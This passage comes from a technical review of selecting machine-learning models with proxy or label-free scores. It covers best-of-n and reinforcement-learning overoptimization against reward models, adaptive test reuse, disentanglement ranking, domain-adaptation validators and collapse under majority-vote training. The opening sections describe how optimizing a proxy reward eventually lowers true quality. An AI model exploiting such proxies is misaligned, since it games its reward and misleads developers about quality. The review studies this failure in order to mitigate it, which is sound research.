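The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. The first curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that value, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the peak comes at 33 candidates (2.5 nats), the gain is gone by about 60,000 candidates (10 nats). Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

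Reinforcement learning needed far more nats than selection did, both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Nats are a good measure of pressure within one method, but a developer can't use them to work out how many candidates would equal a given training run. When the researchers compared the methods by proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. Selection therefore isn't fundamentally safer than reinforcement learning, though it is usually weaker because few developers can afford to train thousands of models to choose from.

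Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K with ordinary best-of-n selection. Subtracting a penalty for answers unfamiliar to the reward model kept accuracy rising.

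Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (*Catastrophic Goodhart*, 2024) checked real reward models for the very large errors that can make an anchor fail. They found no sign of such errors but warned that future sources of reward might have them.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much selection a proxy can bear, given the amount of data used to train it. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labelled comparisons. The highest gain a proxy could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact form is uncertain.

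In this theory, the right amount of selection grows as $\log M$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, so 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more nats of selection. With no comparisons, the theory allows no gain, because comparisons are its only source of information. A label-free score gets its information elsewhere, mainly from what the model learned in pretraining, so this law can't be used to limit selection on that score.

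### Using the same test again and again

The best-of-n formula covers a single choice, but developers often make a long series of choices, each guided by the scores so far. This *adaptive* reuse can extract much more information from a test than a single choice does.

Suppose 100 systems answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, and a developer has the answer key. The best of the 100 will get about 54% right by luck. If the developer instead reverses the answers of every system that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 100, the vote will get about 60% right on these questions. With 1,000 systems, it would get about 79%. On new questions, the vote is right half the time. Picking one system out of 100 uses at most 6.6 bits of information from the test, while deciding whether to reverse each one uses up to 100 bits.

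*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a remedy called *Thresholdout*. The developer never sees the held-out questions and instead asks a program for scores. The program computes each score on both the training and held-out questions. If the two scores are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times. The program also adds random noise to the threshold.

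The paper proves a limit on how much any one held-out question can affect the replies. With a budget of 20, a noise rate of 0.05 and 10,000 held-out questions, changing one question alters the probability of any sequence of replies by at most about 8%. A developer therefore can't learn enough about particular questions to fit a system to them.

Thresholdout doesn't help against empty solutions, because a model that always answers "1" earns its perfect consistency score on the held-out questions too.

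### Choosing networks that agree with each other

The most thorough tests of label-free selection come from research on *disentanglement*. A disentangled network describes a picture with separate numbers for separate factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. In an entangled network, changing one factor changes many of the numbers.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks on seven datasets for *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), using six methods, six settings per method and 50 random starting points per setting. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in quality, method and setting together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. No label-free score they tried, such as how accurately a network could reconstruct its input, consistently tracked quality.

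They also used labels to choose settings on one dataset, then applied those settings to another. The chosen setting did at least as well as a random model in 59.3% of trials, compared with 80.7% when the dataset stayed the same. When the measure of quality changed too, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance. They concluded that selection without labels was an unsolved problem.

Duan, Matthey and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning*, proposed a solution, Unsupervised Disentanglement Ranking (UDR). It trains several networks with the same settings from different starting points, and scores each by how closely its representation matches those of the others. They assume, borrowing from the opening of *Anna Karenina*, that good representations are all alike and bad ones are bad in their own ways. Majority voting similarly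 assumes that right answers agree and wrong ones differ.

UDR had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with four label-based measures, or 0.60 when used to compare networks across different settings. This was a good result, since the label-based measures correlated with each other at 0.67. But Duan and colleagues warned that UDR doesn't penalise a network for learning only some of the factors, and that such networks often score higher than networks that learn all of them. They still suggested it could guide an evolutionary search for better settings.

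A year later, Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, used UDR in much this way. They trained a population of networks and repeatedly replaced weak ones with copies of stronger ones, with new settings. The winning networks learned only the factors that change a picture most, and further training added no others. One had a UDR score of 0.899 but scored only 0.198 on a label-based measure that runs from 0 to 1. UDR had worked well for a single choice but failed when it guided many choices in a row, because of the weakness its inventors had described.

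Estermann and colleagues then took the few factors found by one of these incomplete networks as labels, kept only the pictures in which those factors hardly varied, and trained again to find the next ones. A final network trained on all the labels outperformed earlier label-free methods on two datasets.

UDR has remained useful for lighter selection. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) used it to choose settings for a network used to find concepts inside a language model, and found that it usually tracked true quality. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) found the same, except on one dataset where a strong penalty for complexity produced bad networks that agreed closely with each other. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) also reports this exception. Both papers excluded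 the most extreme settings before applying UDR. This is a sensible precaution, but it requires someone to know which settings are extreme.

### A good correlation with a bad winner

*Domain adaptation* raises the same problem. A developer trains a model on labelled examples of one kind, such as product photographs, and unlabelled examples of another, such as sketches, so that it will work on the sketches. *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) tested label-free scores for this task on a million checkpoints.

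They point out that a score can match accuracy perfectly on every checkpoint but one, which has the highest score and 0% accuracy. The correlation is excellent, but the score is useless for selection because the developer would keep that checkpoint. They therefore used a rank correlation that weights checkpoints with high scores or high accuracy more heavily. In one case, a score based on the model's confidence had an ordinary rank correlation with accuracy of 84.5 out of 100, but only 24.7 with the new weights. Another score fell from 58.5 to zero because the least accurate checkpoints had the highest scores.

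Confidence can fail as a criterion because a model can confidently put every picture in the same class. A score that rewards tight clusters of similar pictures has the same weakness and was consistently the worst in the paper's tests. Two of the paper's own scores did better. One rewards predictions that are both confident and varied, and the other compares the predictions with clusters in the model's representations. For six of the ten training methods, however, accuracy on the labelled photographs was the best criterion on average, so labels for a related task can be more useful than a label-free score.

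Agreement can also estimate accuracy more directly. Baek and colleagues (2022) found that when models' accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data follows a straight line, the agreement between pairs of models often follows nearly the same line. If pairs that agree on 90% of the photographs agree on 70% of the sketches, a model that is 90% accurate on photographs should be about 70% accurate on sketches. This estimate relies on the models' errors differing in the usual way, so it would be unreliable if the developer had trained the models to agree.

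RankMe, a score for networks that learn representations without labels, estimates how many directions the representations really use. It takes the strength of each direction as a share $p_k$ of the total and computes

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\Big).$$

RankMe estimates how many dimensions a network's representations effectively use. If a network represents each photograph with three numbers that all rise and fall with brightness, the score is 1, rising to 3 if the numbers vary independently and equally. RankMe can therefore detect dimensional collapse, but a network that filled its representations with random noise would also score 3. This makes RankMe better suited to rejecting bad candidates than to picking the best one.

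LeJEPA, a 2025 paper on a training method that penalises badly shaped representations, proposes choosing between networks by their training loss. This is convenient, and the loss already penalises the known forms of collapse. However, each candidate has already been trained to have a low loss, and this choice selects for low loss again. Any flaw in the loss therefore affects both steps, and no separate criterion remains to detect it.

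### Collapse as a measurement

He et al. noticed that some models can train on majority votes much longer than others before collapsing. They proposed measuring this with the *Model Collapse Step*, the training step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1%. A model that lasts longer probably started with more confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so it should also gain more from later training on true answers.

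He and colleagues tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, which collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195. Models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 problems when trained on true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than a common alternative, which measures how much more often a model gets at least one right answer in 256 attempts than in a single attempt. Finding the collapse step for all seven models took about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion for training them on true answers.

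The correlation comes from only seven models, three that collapsed early and four that collapsed late. Much of it may reflect the difference between these two groups, which is little help in choosing between two strong models. The comparison also has to use the same training settings for every model, because smaller batches or more samples per problem cause earlier collapse. The order of the models stayed fairly stable when He and colleagues changed these settings.

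They say the method needs no correct answers, but checking whether a reward is correct normally requires them. A developer without an answer key might look for other signs, such as the sudden jump in reward that Shafayat and colleagues saw when their model collapsed. Nobody seems to have tested whether such a jump predicts later gains as well.

### Working rules for choosing

The number of candidates should depend on how common degenerate ones are. If they make up 1% of the pool, choosing among five candidates keeps the risk of picking one just below 5%. Developers rarely know this share, and it takes many checks to establish that it is low. If they inspect 300 candidates and find no degenerate ones, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the share is below about 1%.

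When more candidates are available, accepting one that passes a threshold set in advance is safer than choosing the one with the highest score. A second criterion helps if the systems that wrongly pass it differ from those that wrongly pass the first. If it rejects 90% of the collapsed candidates and few of the good ones, the share of collapsed candidates falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance that one is chosen from 100 candidates falls from 63% to about 10%. If both criteria measure agreement, the second may reject none of the collapsed candidates. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) applies a similar idea to learned rewards by combining several reward models.

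A small labelled sample adds the most. Suppose a developer tests the candidate with the highest label-free score on 20 labelled questions, and moves on to the next candidate if it gets fewer than seven right. A model with 60% accuracy passes more than 99% of the time, and a collapsed model with 5% accuracy almost never does. But the test can't make fine distinctions. A model with 30% accuracy would pass 39% of the time, and reliably telling 60% accuracy from 65% could take well over a thousand questions. So it makes sense to use labels to rule out very inaccurate candidates and the label-free score to choose among the rest.

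*Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels* (2019) found that a very small number of labels, even noisy ones, was enough to choose between networks trained without labels. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) describes the experiments, which used 100 to 1,000 labelled examples. In one version, each label had a 10% chance of being random. Using the labels in training as well gave even better results, but a developer who does that should keep some back for the final choice.
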